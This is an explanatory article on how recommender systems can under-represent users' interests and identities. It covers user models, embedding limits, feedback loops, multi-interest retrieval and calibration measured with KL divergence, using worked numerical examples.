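# Under-representation of users' identities and interests in recommender systems, and how it is measured

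## What does a recommender system record about a person, and where can part of that person go missing?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks a few items for each person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommender systems fill the Netflix home page and decide which video plays next on TikTok. To choose differently for different people, the software needs a representation of each person, called the user model. It can be as simple as a list of topics or as opaque as a row of a thousand numbers. The ranked items a person is shown are called their feed.

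A user model always leaves out facts about the person, and usually nobody minds. A film service, for example, doesn't need to know its subscribers' shoe sizes. An omission matters when it concerns something that the person regards as part of who they are and that would change what they want to watch, read or hear. Identity in this sense includes interests, even minor ones such as beekeeping; values, such as a commitment to eating no meat; and membership of social groups, whether religious, ethnic, sexual or regional.

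*User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces the idea of a user model to the late 1970s and to programs such as Grundy, which grew out of work that Elaine Rich published in 1979. Grundy recommended novels by assigning readers to stereotypes, which were ready-made sets of characteristics, and picking books to suit. In the 2000s researchers turned to profiles that software infers from what people do online, and since the late 2010s almost all new work has relied on deep neural networks. These networks describe a person with a row of learned numbers, which is harder for that person to object to than a stereotype because the numbers have no names.

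### From clicks to a feed

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan sorts the data recommender systems use about a person into three kinds: interactions with other accounts, demographic facts such as age and location, and behaviour such as clicks, likes and seconds of watching. Behaviour matters most because there is so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Demographic facts help with new users, about whom the platform has little other data, but soon become less important.

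One way to turn that record into a user model is matrix factorisation, the technique that pulled ahead in a contest Netflix launched in 2006. Netflix released 100 million film ratings from half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate predictions. Matrix factorisation starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and mostly empty cells. Suppose, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay does, that videos differ only in how funny and how informative they are, and that each viewer cares about one or both of these qualities. An algorithm can work out two numbers for each video and two for each viewer from the filled cells alone, without anyone labelling the qualities "funny" or "informative". Multiplying a viewer's numbers by the video's matching numbers and adding the results gives roughly the rating in a filled cell, and a prediction for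 an empty one.

A viewer's pair of numbers is a small embedding, which is a list of numbers that places a user or an item in a space where closeness predicts engagement. People who reacted alike in the past are placed near each other and near the items they tend to react to. Working systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers and usually compute them with a neural network, but the embeddings work the same way.

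When someone opens the app, the system first uses a quick filter, called candidate selection, because examining millions of items closely would take too long. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the system keeps every item whose embedding is similar enough to the user's, and errs on the side of keeping too many. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code that the social network X released in 2025 and found that this step gathers some 1,700 posts. Part of the matching relies on grouping about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities of interest. If no retrieval route picks up a post at this step, the system does not score it and cannot recommend it.

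Ranking comes next. On Disney+, the model in *DRanker* (2026) takes a viewer's history and current session and produces two figures for each candidate title: a score for engagement, and the length of engagement to expect. Social platforms predict more kinds of reaction and add them up with weights. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022). Leaving aside its terms for viewing time and for things like clickbait, it runs:

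Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share)

Each P is the predicted probability that this particular user will react in that way. In an invented example, a woman follows football closely and also likes poetry. For a football clip, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, so the clip scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.26. For a poem it predicts 20%, 1% and 0.1%, which gives 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.24. The football clip ranks higher even though she is twice as likely to like the poem. If the company cut the weight on shares from 10 to 5, the poem would rank higher, at 0.235 against 0.21, even though her interests had not changed.

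Real weights look much like this, only with more terms. An unsigned walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link, against minus 234 for reporting the post. These figures multiply predicted probabilities, so one actual report does not wipe out 468 actual likes. They also go out of date quickly: platforms adjust their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

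The last step, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole. X's August code multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and of the third by 0.4375, because someone who reacts to one prolific author would otherwise get a page full of that author's posts. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation among the usual aims at this stage. On X, 35 posts out of a few thousand remain after this step.

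Recommender systems predict any one person's behavior poorly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms in 2023, and a little over 5% on TikTok. It explains that people are not very predictable, and that the systems do far better in the aggregate. A user model can therefore be useful to a platform while being wrong about much of the person it represents.

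### Traits without a field

Under-representation cannot be found by checking which fields a company stores, because a recommender system can partly capture a trait that has no field. Black Netflix users complained that the service illustrated films for them with pictures of Black actors, in one case two who played minor characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask members for their race. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that both sides could be right, because race shapes viewing to some degree, so a system that sorts people by viewing history will partly reconstruct race, or something close to it, without anyone intending it.

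The reconstruction may not match any group that people would recognise. Brown borrows an example in which the recent purchase of a novelty sweater predicts behaviour better than age or gender does, so the system groups people by that purchase. The same may be true of the 145,000 communities on X. Bekavac and Mayer found the code that forms these communities but nothing in the release about what any of them means. One may correspond closely to Sikhs in Canada, or to no group that has a name.

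Sensitive categories can also enter the record through the items. X's 2025 code has an optional layer in which the company's language model, Grok, labels posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no ranking step or filter that uses it. However, a logging function, which is off by default, can count how many posts of each leaning each viewer received.

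So the lack of a field for religion proves little about whether a system represents a user's faith. A behavioural model captures only the part of someone's faith that affects what they click. That may be a lot for a person who watches sermons every night, but close to nothing for someone who prays five times a day and never looks at religious content online, even though no engineer decided to leave it out.

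### Three ways to lose something

Suppose a man plays racing games on a Nintendo console and strategy games on another platform, which recommends only strategy games because its user model has no record of the racing games. This difference between the person and the user model is a profile gap. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) recreates this situation in an experiment, where the language model that ranks games for the platform receives the player's recent activity there but not their history from Nintendo or Xbox. A platform can narrow the gap by showing people unfamiliar material and recording what they take up, and TikTok is known for doing this a lot. But exploration uses some of people's attention on material they may not like, so recommending more of the same is safer.

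The user model for the woman with the football clips does contain poetry, and it correctly predicts how much she likes it. But if enough football clips score 0.26, the poems that score 0.24 never appear in her feed. This difference between what the user model contains and what the feed shows is called a delivery gap. Researchers who study it often look at calibration, which is how closely the mix of categories in the feed matches the mix in the person's history. Calibration is a slightly different concern from filter bubbles, where personalisation itself narrows what a person sees, because a narrow feed may be accurate for someone with narrow tastes.

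Then there is the Welsh speaker who wants cookery videos in Welsh, on a platform where hardly anyone posts them. The user model may be right and the ranking fair, and the feed will still come up short, because the catalogue does. This is a supply gap. A platform's own rules can produce something similar. X's 2025 code discarded every post older than 48 hours before scoring, which is no loss to followers of the news, but a hobby whose enthusiasts write once a month would have had nothing eligible on most days, however rich its archive. (In the August 2026 code the age limits vary with the source of the post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.)

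To the user, all of these gaps look the same because something is missing in each case, but the remedies have little in common. A settings page that asks people to tick their interests would help the man with the racing games but not the woman, whose interest in poetry is already on file. Even a perfect ranking formula could not recommend recipes in Welsh if the catalogue has none. The gaps also require different evidence. To establish a profile gap, researchers have to learn something about the person from outside the platform. For a delivery gap, they have to compare the feed with the user model, or at least with the history behind it. For a supply gap, they have to count the relevant items in the catalogue.

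### Missing compared with what?

We can only say that something is missing from a feed or a user model by comparing it with a reference point. Four reference points are common, and the choice between them can determine whether anything counts as missing.

The easiest record of a person's interests to collect is their past behaviour, because companies already have it and don't need to interview anyone. If a third of what someone watched was documentaries, a feed with no documentaries leaves out part of their interests. This record is somewhat circular, though, because people could only click on what earlier feeds had shown them.

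Another source is the person's own account of their interests, beliefs and affiliations. It can include things that left no trace on the platform, but forgetfulness and the wish to look well-read also distort it.

What people report about themselves can differ from the preferences they endorse on reflection. Someone may truthfully report that they watch celebrity gossip every evening and still wish that they didn't. Philosophers call wants about one's own wants second-order desires. Brown illustrates how little behaviour reveals about them with the example of a viewer who stops on a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more, or the video may have caught his eye even though he thinks it a waste of time. He may have hated it, or his spouse may have been talking to him while it played. A feed that responds with more of the same matches his past behaviour in all four cases,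 but matches what he would endorse in perhaps one. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that clicks and views over-represent fast, reactive responses at the expense of considered ones, especially where people get through a great many items.

The remaining reference point is group membership. An auditor can check whether a feed suits what members of a person's group tend to want, or whether the system serves that group as well as it serves others. Comparing groups can show that a recommender works worse for older women than for young men, which no single feed could reveal. Group membership is a crude measure for an individual, because members of the same group can want different things.

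An imaginary case of Brown's shows that how well a feed represents someone can depend on the reference point. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family, moved abroad, made progressive Muslim friends and now considers herself a progressive Muslim. Much of her feed is aimed at conservative Muslim women. The feed does tolerably well by group membership, since she is a Muslim woman and it shows her content made for Muslim women. But it fails by her own account of herself, on the point she cares about. It also fails by the standard of reflection, because she embraces being a progressive and doesn't just report it as a label.

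A feed can also misrepresent a person's past behaviour. In Brown's example, Farah assumes that her feed mirrors her clicks, concludes that she must still behave like a conservative, and begins to avoid her relatives. But Brown then supposes that she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, and that the system relies mainly on her address. In that case, she may have been clicking like a progressive all along, and the feed misses that too. Farah cannot tell whether the feed reflects her clicks or her address.

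### People who watch and people who post

On most large platforms, the same person can both view and post content, and the recommender system can fail them in either role. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) separates the two roles when it sorts 144 articles by the level at which each measures an effect. Individual-level effects include whether a person comes across a wider range of items, while item-level effects include whether an item reaches a wider range of people, which also concerns whoever made it.

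A comedian who performs in sign language might have a feed full of the comedy she loves, while her own clips reach almost nobody. The system models her interests well as a user but rarely shows her work as an author. The reverse happens when signing comedians do well on a platform but a deaf viewer who wants signed comedy sees none of it, because the system has missed that interest.

Much of the public argument about recommenders concerns authors. Charges of "shadowbanning", for example, allege that a platform quietly limits someone's reach. Small interventions can have large effects. In a simulation for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, making users 10% less likely to see a post hardly changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely cut it tenfold. Recommenders can also favor some authors. Bekavac and Mayer report that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers'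 posts by four for followers and by two for everyone else.

The creator and viewer sides affect each other. If a system gives low rankings to creators who serve a small community, that community sees less content relevant to it, and if those creators then stop publishing, the delivery gap becomes a supply gap. But evidence about one side is not evidence about the other. For example, some platforms now adjust their rankings for fairness between male and female creators, and such an adjustment can fully succeed without changing any viewer's user model.

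## Why can a smaller interest vanish even when the data contain it?

Suppose 70% of the football follower's clicks are on football and 30% are on poetry, and her user model records these proportions exactly. Poetry can still disappear from her feed without anyone making a mistake, because a system that tries to predict her next click will usually be more accurate if it leaves poetry out.

### Accuracy favours the larger interest

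Suppose a user picks football 70% of the time and poetry 30% of the time. Her feed has one slot, and the system succeeds when the item in it belongs to the category she picks next. If the slot always shows football, the system succeeds 70% of the time. If the slot mirrors her interests, showing football 70% of the time and poetry 30% of the time, it matches her choice on football in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and on poetry in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for a total of 58%. Representing her interests more accurately therefore lowers the system's success rate.

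The same holds for any uneven split. If the larger interest has a share p, showing only that interest gives an expected accuracy (2p − 1)(1 − p) higher than the proportional feed does, which is a positive difference when p is between a half and one. Even someone whose interests split 51 to 49 gets only the larger one, because showing it alone has an expected accuracy of 51%, compared with 50.02% for the proportional feed.

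The argument has two weak points. It assumes that the system can't tell when she wants which. If she reads poems on the morning train and the system takes the time of day into account, the most accurate feed shows poems in the morning. It also depends on how engineers score a longer list. Ten slots scored one by one call for ten football clips. But if a single match anywhere in the list counts as a success, a list of nine clips and one poem always contains the right category, and the poem earns its place. (Calibrated re-ranking takes another route and corrects the mix after scoring.)

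Training can lose the preferences of small groups of people in the same way. If 90 listeners all like the same ten hits, and ten others like five obscure tracks and none of the hits, the first group has 900 likes and the second has 50. A model with only one number per listener and per track does best by reproducing the 900 likes and predicting nothing for the other ten people. It then accounts for about 95% of all likes but is useless to a tenth of the users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves a more general result. If the two groups' tastes don't overlap and the learning procedure allows a small loss, it may drop the minority's preferences entirely while capturing the majority's perfectly. As a remedy, the paper studies having majority users deliberately give high ratings to items the minority likes.

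### One vector for two distant interests

In the cases so far, the system could have shown poems, but there was a reason it didn't. A system that uses an embedding may be unable to show both interests together.

Engineers at Pinterest, where people save pictures to boards, report in *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (Fan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that dominant interests tend to overwhelm a user's embedding. In their example, a user had saved pictures about food and education, but the top candidates covered neither. Engineers at Snapchat describe a similar case in *SetMIR* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026). A user's shopping history ranged from dresses and shoes to handbags, but a model with one embedding for the user retrieved only trousers.

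*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) gives a geometric explanation. Systems that learn from similar users pass on dislikes as well as likes. If most people who love one thing dislike another, the model places the two far apart, and it can't place the rare person who loves both close to both. The paper calls a set of K items *jointly accessible* if some user vector gives exactly those K items the K highest scores. The vector doesn't have to belong to an actual person, so if a set isn't jointly accessible, learning more about a user can't make it their top K.

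A case with four items and two slots shows how a set can fail. Give each item two numbers, one for football and one for poetry:

- a, a football clip, at (1, 0)
- b, a poem, at (0, 1)
- m, a popular sketch about a goalkeeper who writes sonnets, at (0.8, 0.8)
- n, a clip about something else entirely, at (0, 0)

No single user vector can put both the football clip and the poem in the top two. A user with the vector (x, y) gives the clip a score of x, the poem y, the sketch 0.8(x + y) and n 0. For the clip and the poem to fill both slots, each must beat n, so x and y must both be positive. But then the sketch's score is at least 1.6 times the smaller of x and y, so it beats at least one of the two. For example, a user at (0.7, 0.3) gets the sketch, which scores 0.8, and the clip, which scores 0.7, but not the poem, which scores 0.3.

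Each item can still rank first for some user. The vector (1, −1) ranks the football clip first, (−1, 1) the poem, (1, 1) the sketch and (−1, −1) the unrelated clip. But no vector produces the combination, so checking items one at a time would miss the problem.

Guo and colleagues give a general test. They add up the vectors in every possible set of K items and plot each sum as a point. A set is jointly accessible exactly when its sum is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. This is because a set fills the feed when its total score is higher than that of every other set of the same size. The total score is the dot product of the user vector and the set's sum, so the highest-scoring set is the one whose sum lies furthest in the direction of the user vector, and only a corner can lie strictly further than every other point.

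In the example, the football clip and the poem add up to (1, 1). This is a weighted average of the sums for three pairs that include the sketch: 0.2 of (1.8, 0.8) for the sketch and the clip, 0.2 of (0.8, 1.8) for the sketch and the poem, and 0.6 of (0.8, 0.8) for the sketch and n. For any user vector, the score of the clip and the poem is the same weighted average of those three pairs' scores, so at least one of the three scores at least as well.

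The problem goes away if the user has two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each fills one slot. The first vector scores the football clip at 1, the second scores the poem at 1, and both score the sketch at 0.8, so the clip and the poem fill the two slots. Guo and colleagues use a slightly different rule, which gives each item its highest score from any of the user's vectors, but it also picks the clip and the poem. They prove that K vectors are enough to fill K slots with any K items, as long as every item can rank first for some user.

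To see how often real tastes run into this limit, Guo and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model on nine million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and examined the 400 most popular films. Only 8.1% of the 79,800 possible pairs were any user's top two, although 89% of the films could be recommended individually. The 8.1% is weak evidence of the limit, because there were fewer users than pairs and many people like the same films. In an artificial dataset of the same size, where the researchers knew everyone's true preferences, a perfect recommender would have shown only 53.5% of pairs, while the trained model showed 35.7%.

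A second test on MovieLens is more telling because its users should be easy to satisfy. For each pair of films, the researchers constructed an imaginary user who liked only those two. For most pairs, they found no vector that put both films on top, though their search was approximate and may have missed some that would have worked.

They also built an artificial population in which a fifth of the users belonged to a minority. These users liked items from a minority topic and from one mainstream topic. Based on their true preferences, about 45% of their recommendations should have come from the minority topic. With the trained model, over 99% did, and the two topics never appeared together in the same two-item feed. These users lost the interest they shared with everyone else, so a feed can reduce people to their minority background as well as erase it. But the researchers had deliberately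 placed the minority topic far from the others, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible, not how common it is among real minorities.

### What could a user ever be shown?

Guo and colleagues built on the idea of reachability from *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019). An item is reachable for a user if some allowed change to that user's ratings would cause the system to recommend it. A user's *recourse* is the share of unseen items that the user can reach. The catalogue's *availability* is the share of items that at least one user can reach.

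Adding a video at (0.4, 0.4) to the example shows how an item can be unavailable to everyone. Its score is always half the sketch's, so the sketch outscores it when its score is positive, and n outscores it when its score is negative. In a feed with one slot, nobody will see this video, however they rate other items. Dean and colleagues prove that the items available in such a feed are exactly the corners of the convex hull of the item vectors.

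For longer feeds the exact calculation takes too long, so a shortcut places an imaginary user exactly at a film's own vector and checks whether the film makes the list. A film that passes is certainly available, but one that fails might still be available to a user with a different vector. On MovieLens, which has 10,681 films, only about 60% passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films when the model used 16 numbers per film. About 99% passed when it used 256 or 512. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings, although some equally obscure films passed.

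Larger embeddings can also make it harder for users to change what they are recommended. Users can move a vector of 256 numbers anywhere if they control the ratings of 256 sufficiently different films, but few newcomers do. When Dean and colleagues let users react to only five new films, smaller models let them reach more of the catalogue. Five random films also opened up slightly more of it than the five with the highest predicted ratings. A film that is available in principle can therefore still be out of reach for someone with a short history.

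### How many numbers are enough?

A model that stores one number per user and per item can produce only two rankings, one order and its reverse. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) prove in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* that with d numbers per user and per item, and n items in the catalogue, a model can produce at most n raised to the power K or 2d, whichever is smaller, different top-K lists. A catalogue of 1,000 items allows about 10³⁰ ordered lists of ten. A model with two numbers per user and per item can produce at most 10¹² of them, or one in a billion billion.

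With five or more numbers per embedding, this bound no longer excludes any list of ten, and commercial systems use hundreds. But in experiments on film, music and product-review data, Ohsaka and Togashi found that small embeddings pushed recommendations towards popular items even at 64 numbers. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed widely in how much of the catalogue they recommended. A company that compares only accuracy could pick the smaller, cheaper model without noticing this difference.

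More dimensions do help in principle. If the four items each get a third number, 1 for the sketch and 0 for the rest, the user vector (1, 1, −1) scores the football clip and the poem at 1 each, the sketch at 0.6 and the unrelated clip at 0. The football clip and the poem can now be the top two, which was impossible with two numbers, because the model can represent a taste for football and for poetry without a taste for the mixture.

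*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the items sit in ideal positions, some vector with 2k + 1 dimensions (the numbers that make it up) can pick out any given k of them, however large the catalogue. For ten items, that is 21 dimensions. But the margin, which is how clearly the scores separate the chosen items from the rest, can be tiny. For ten items out of a million, the construction guarantees a margin that starts with more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point, so the slightest error would undo the selection. Achieving the best possible margin takes a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k times the logarithm of the catalogue's size.

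Vectors can need many numbers when k is large. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) calculate that, with a realistic gap between scores, each vector needs at least 52 numbers to pick out any ten of a million documents, and at least 3,296 to pick out any thousand. Most web search uses vectors with fewer than 1,000. These results are for search queries and documents, but the same mathematics applies if a user vector replaces the query. Candidate selection is closer to the thousand-item case, since X gathers about 1,700 posts at that step.

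However, no real audience needs every possible set of a thousand posts, because interests come in clusters. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs worst-case patterns of relevance for which the dimension a single vector needs grows exponentially, but people's tastes may not resemble those patterns.

In practice, training seems to be a tighter constraint than embedding size. When Guo and colleagues increased their embeddings to as many as 128 numbers on artificial data, predictions became more accurate, but users still didn't receive a wider range of pairs. At 64 numbers, suitable user vectors mostly existed, but standard training didn't find them. Bangachev and colleagues also found that one common training formula separated the items in far fewer dimensions than another. Adding numbers to an embedding therefore may not help a minor interest.

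### Three rounds of feedback

A feed also produces the data for the next version of the user model. Suppose the football follower sees 100 items per round and clicks on half of the football items and half of the poetry items. Before the first round, the system has recorded 70 football clicks and 30 poetry clicks. In each round, it allots slots to each interest in proportion to the square of that interest's clicks in the previous round, which is a mild form of the preference for larger interests.

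| Round | Football shown | Poems shown | Football clicked | Poems clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 42 | 8 |
| 2 | 96 | 4 | 48 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

After three rounds, the user appears from the data to have no interest in poetry, even though she clicked on half the poems each time she was shown any. Dividing clicks by views would have revealed her interest in the first two rounds, but not in the third, when she was shown no poems and the rate could not be calculated. Reserving five slots for poems in each round would have continued to provide evidence of her interest, at two or three clicks a round.

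The feedback loop amplifies an initial tilt toward the larger interest, which can come from optimizing for accuracy or from an embedding with too few dimensions. Without that tilt, if the system had allotted slots in proportion to clicks, the feed would have stayed at 70 to 30, apart from chance.

Common training methods treat a user's lack of engagement with an item as a negative sign. Training for the retrieval models at Pinterest and Snapchat raises the scores of items a user engaged with and lowers the scores of items taken from other people's activity, whether the user saw and ignored those items or never had the chance to see them.

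Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui (2020), in *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery*, define a user's *blind spot* as the kinds of item that are relevant to the user but that the user has never seen. They prove that the average number of new kinds a user discovers falls exponentially from round to round under three assumptions: the user sees only what the system recommends, the system learns only from what the user has seen, and it always ranks kinds close to the familiar ones above the rest. The last assumption already implies most of the conclusion, because a system that always ranks familiar kinds first will run out of new ones to show. The proof is more useful for identifying what can prevent the decline, such as users searching for themselves, friends sending them links, and platforms recommending unfamiliar items to learn more about users' interests.

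Small embeddings make the loop worse. Ohsaka and Togashi trained models on half of each user's known likes and had each model recommend 50 items per user. They added the recommended items that the user liked to the training data, retrained the model, and repeated this several times. On the film data, models with embeddings of 128 and 256 numbers did worse than a model with 64 in the first round but better in later ones. A conventional test covers only the first round, so it would have favoured the 64-number model. On the music data, the small model kept finding items that users liked, but these came from a small part of the catalogue.

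The most detailed simulation is in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two more years with each of eight recommenders, which they retrained as the data accumulated. Simulated people made each choice either from a list of 20 recommendations or on their own, and the researchers varied the share made from the list, called the adoption rate, from 0 to 100%. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches one when a few items make up nearly all of their consumption.

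By the end of the two years, people who had followed more recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly. The difference was large on Last.fm and slight on Amazon. But on Amazon, purchases as a whole became more concentrated. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. With three of the recommenders, the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled.

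Individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, three people each buy pasta once and their favourite drink nine times. The drinks are coffee, tea and cocoa. A recommender then steers each person towards buying five coffees and five pastas. Each person's purchases are now evenly split, so their individual diversity scores rise. But the group now buys two products instead of four, and the tea drinker no longer buys tea.

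The two measures don't always conflict. On Last.fm, ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends items similar to those a person already has, produced the largest gains in both at full adoption. SpectralCF also made individual listening there more even, but mostly by spreading it among artists people already played.

Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each simulation over time, and individual consumption became less even in all of them. They attribute this to the feedback loop and call the apparent gain in diversity illusory. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because consumption also became less even in control runs where nobody followed any recommendation. The simulated people drew 80% of their independent options from bestsellers and their own past purchases, so they would have repeated items even without recommendations. The measure may add to the trend, since someone's first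 ten purchases are often all different and repeats build up later. It also counts items rather than topics, so it can't show whether anyone lost a whole interest, and only field evidence can establish whether real feeds narrow.

### Several vectors per person

If one vector can't be close to two distant interests, an obvious remedy is to give each person several vectors. *BACH* (2026) traces the rule of scoring an item by its best match among a user's vectors to MaxMF, an early matrix factorisation model. Three later systems brought the idea into or close to large-scale use, and each makes its vectors differently. MIND, built for the Chinese shopping site Tmall in 2019, sorts the items in a person's history into clusters through several rounds of adjustment. ComiRec (2020) computes several weighted averages of the history, each with its own learned weights. Pinterest's PinnerSage (2020) clusters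 people's past activity offline, before they open the app.

The gains from using several vectors can be large. Liu and colleagues trained versions of their Snapchat model with different numbers of vectors and measured recall, the share of products a user engaged with over the following three days that appeared among the top candidates. The total number of candidates stayed about the same, so the comparison was fair. Compared with one vector, three raised recall in the top ten by 37.5%, and ten raised it by 55%. Increasing the number to fifteen added almost nothing, and the model then used fewer than eight on average. Recall for the first candidate alone rose by only 13%, so most of the benefit came from covering a wider range of products further down the list.

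But recall is an average over all users and products, so it can rise just because the model handles big interests better. The trousers example shows a single user, whom the researchers chose. The interests are also product categories in advertisements, which are quite different from a faith or a language.

Extra vectors often go unused, a problem engineers call interest collapse. The usual training method assigns each item a person engaged with to the closest of their vectors, then moves that vector closer to the item. The same vector is then closest to the next item too, so the others don't get updated. Fan and colleagues saw some models degenerate into single-vector models this way. *MIMA* (2026) reports that on industrial data, multi-interest models generally beat single-interest ones, and that early designs such as MIND had the worst collapse.

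Newer systems mostly differ in how they keep smaller interests from vanishing. Fan and colleagues start their clusters as far apart as possible and assign each item in the history to only one cluster. Liu and colleagues match each vector to at most one of the items it should predict, so no vector can be matched to all of them. When they switched back to the usual method, the average number of active vectors fell from 6.7 out of ten to 2.2, and recall in the top ten dropped by 36.5%.

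Two other designs account for the size of each interest. *BACH* learns a share for each of a user's vectors and uses those shares to weight retrieval. *GemiRec* (2025) keeps a dictionary of possible interests, estimates how likely each one is for the user, and draws from that distribution before looking for items. If its estimates are right, an interest with a 30% probability should come up in about three draws out of ten, even when another interest is more likely.

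The main drawback of using several vectors per person is the extra searching. Each vector needs its own search of the catalogue, and all the searches share one limit on candidates, so duplicates crowd out useful results. Liu and colleagues reduce this waste by predicting which vectors a person currently needs and dropping near-copies. This cut the average number of searches from ten to 6.7 and lost less than 1% of recall in the top ten. Each item still has only one vector, so companies can keep their existing indexes.

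Guo and colleagues' guarantee is far from practical because it requires as many vectors as the list has slots, and no company will run thousands of searches to fill a list of thousands of candidates. Ten vectors are enough only if the items a person wants lie close together in a few clusters.

More vectors also cannot recover interests that are missing from the model's input. The Snapchat model reads only a person's latest 40 actions. If 2% of someone's activity concerns beekeeping and is scattered at random, there is a 45% chance that none of it appears in those 40 actions. Pinterest gets around this partly by running separate searches for topics that people have chosen to follow, which can bring back long-term interests missing from the recent history.

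All of these models work at the candidate stage. In a live test of about a week, Snapchat added the new retrieval source without changing its ranking model. The rate at which people went on to actions such as purchases rose by 3.1%, and clicks rose by 0.2%. For the football follower, a second vector would put poems among the candidates, but they would still score 0.24 against the football clips' 0.26.

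## How is the mismatch between a person's history and their feed calculated?

Most researchers use a method that Steck proposed in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018). If someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, Steck reasons, about 70% of their recommendations should be romances and 30% action films. A feed that keeps these proportions is well calibrated. Because the method compares the feed with past behaviour, it can find delivery gaps but not profile gaps. An interest that never led to a click is missing from both the history and the feed.

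### From two lists to one number

The first step is to turn the history into shares. Each film counts once, split equally among its genres, so a romantic comedy adds a half to romance and a half to comedy. The total for a genre, divided by the number of films, is that genre's share of the history, written p. Films can also carry weights, for example to make recent ones count more, in which case the divisor is the sum of all the films' weights. (Anyone copying the formula should take it from Steck. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in a survey also called *Calibrated Recommendations*, print a version that divides by the weights of the films in that genre only, which would give the person above a share of 100% for romance and 100% for action.)

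The same sum over the recommended items gives the feed's shares, written q. The weights can reflect position, since people give more attention to the top of a list. Suppose a feed has three football clips and one poem, and its four positions have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The poem makes up 48% of the feed if it comes first and 12% if it comes last.

Steck then compares p with q using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

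Divergence = the sum, over all categories, of p × ln(p / q)

The result is zero when the feed and the history have the same proportions, and it grows as they move apart. But if an interest from the history is missing from the feed, q is zero and the formula divides by zero. Steck avoids this by smoothing, which mixes a little of the history into the feed's shares by replacing q with 0.99q + 0.01p.

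Suppose the football follower's history is 70% football, 25% poetry and 5% beekeeping. Her feed of 20 items has 18 football clips, two poems and nothing about beekeeping.

| | History (p) | Feed (q) | Feed after smoothing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.898 | −0.17 |
| Poetry | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.1015 | +0.23 |
| Beekeeping | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0005 | +0.23 |

The divergence is 0.28. Beekeeping adds 0.23, the shortage of poems adds about as much, and the surplus of football subtracts 0.17. Beekeeping therefore doesn't account for four-fifths of the mismatch, even though 0.23 is about four-fifths of 0.28.

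KL divergence is sensitive to small shares, so a 5% interest can count as much as a 25% one. In Steck's example, cutting a genre from 2% to 1% counts as a larger discrepancy than cutting one from 50% to 49%. This makes the measure useful for detecting lost minor interests. However, the penalty for a lost interest depends on the smoothing, since it equals p times the logarithm of one over the smoothing constant, or 4.6p here. With a constant of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the same feed would have a divergence of 0.40, so figures from two studies are comparable only if they were calculated with the same smoothing.

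### How much of the gap is chance?

A short feed can omit a small interest by chance. If beekeeping makes up 5% of a person's history and a system draws 20 items at random in proportion to that history, each item has a 95% chance of being about something else. About 36% of such feeds (0.95^20) would therefore contain no beekeeping. The feed would need 59 items for that chance to fall below 5%.

Chance also raises the divergence. Random 20-item feeds drawn in the right proportions have an average divergence of about 0.10, and about 4% of them have a divergence at least as high as the football follower's feed, so her feed is probably worse than chance. The missing beekeeping alone would be weak evidence of that, because the random feeds that happen to contain no beekeeping items average 0.21.

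Averaging over many users doesn't remove this noise. The divergence is never negative, so chance mismatches in different users' feeds can't cancel out, and a platform with a million users and fair random feeds would still average 0.10. A reported average therefore needs to be compared with the average for random feeds of the same length. A recommender can score below that baseline because it doesn't have to draw at random. For example, 14 football clips, five poems and one video about bees would match her history exactly.

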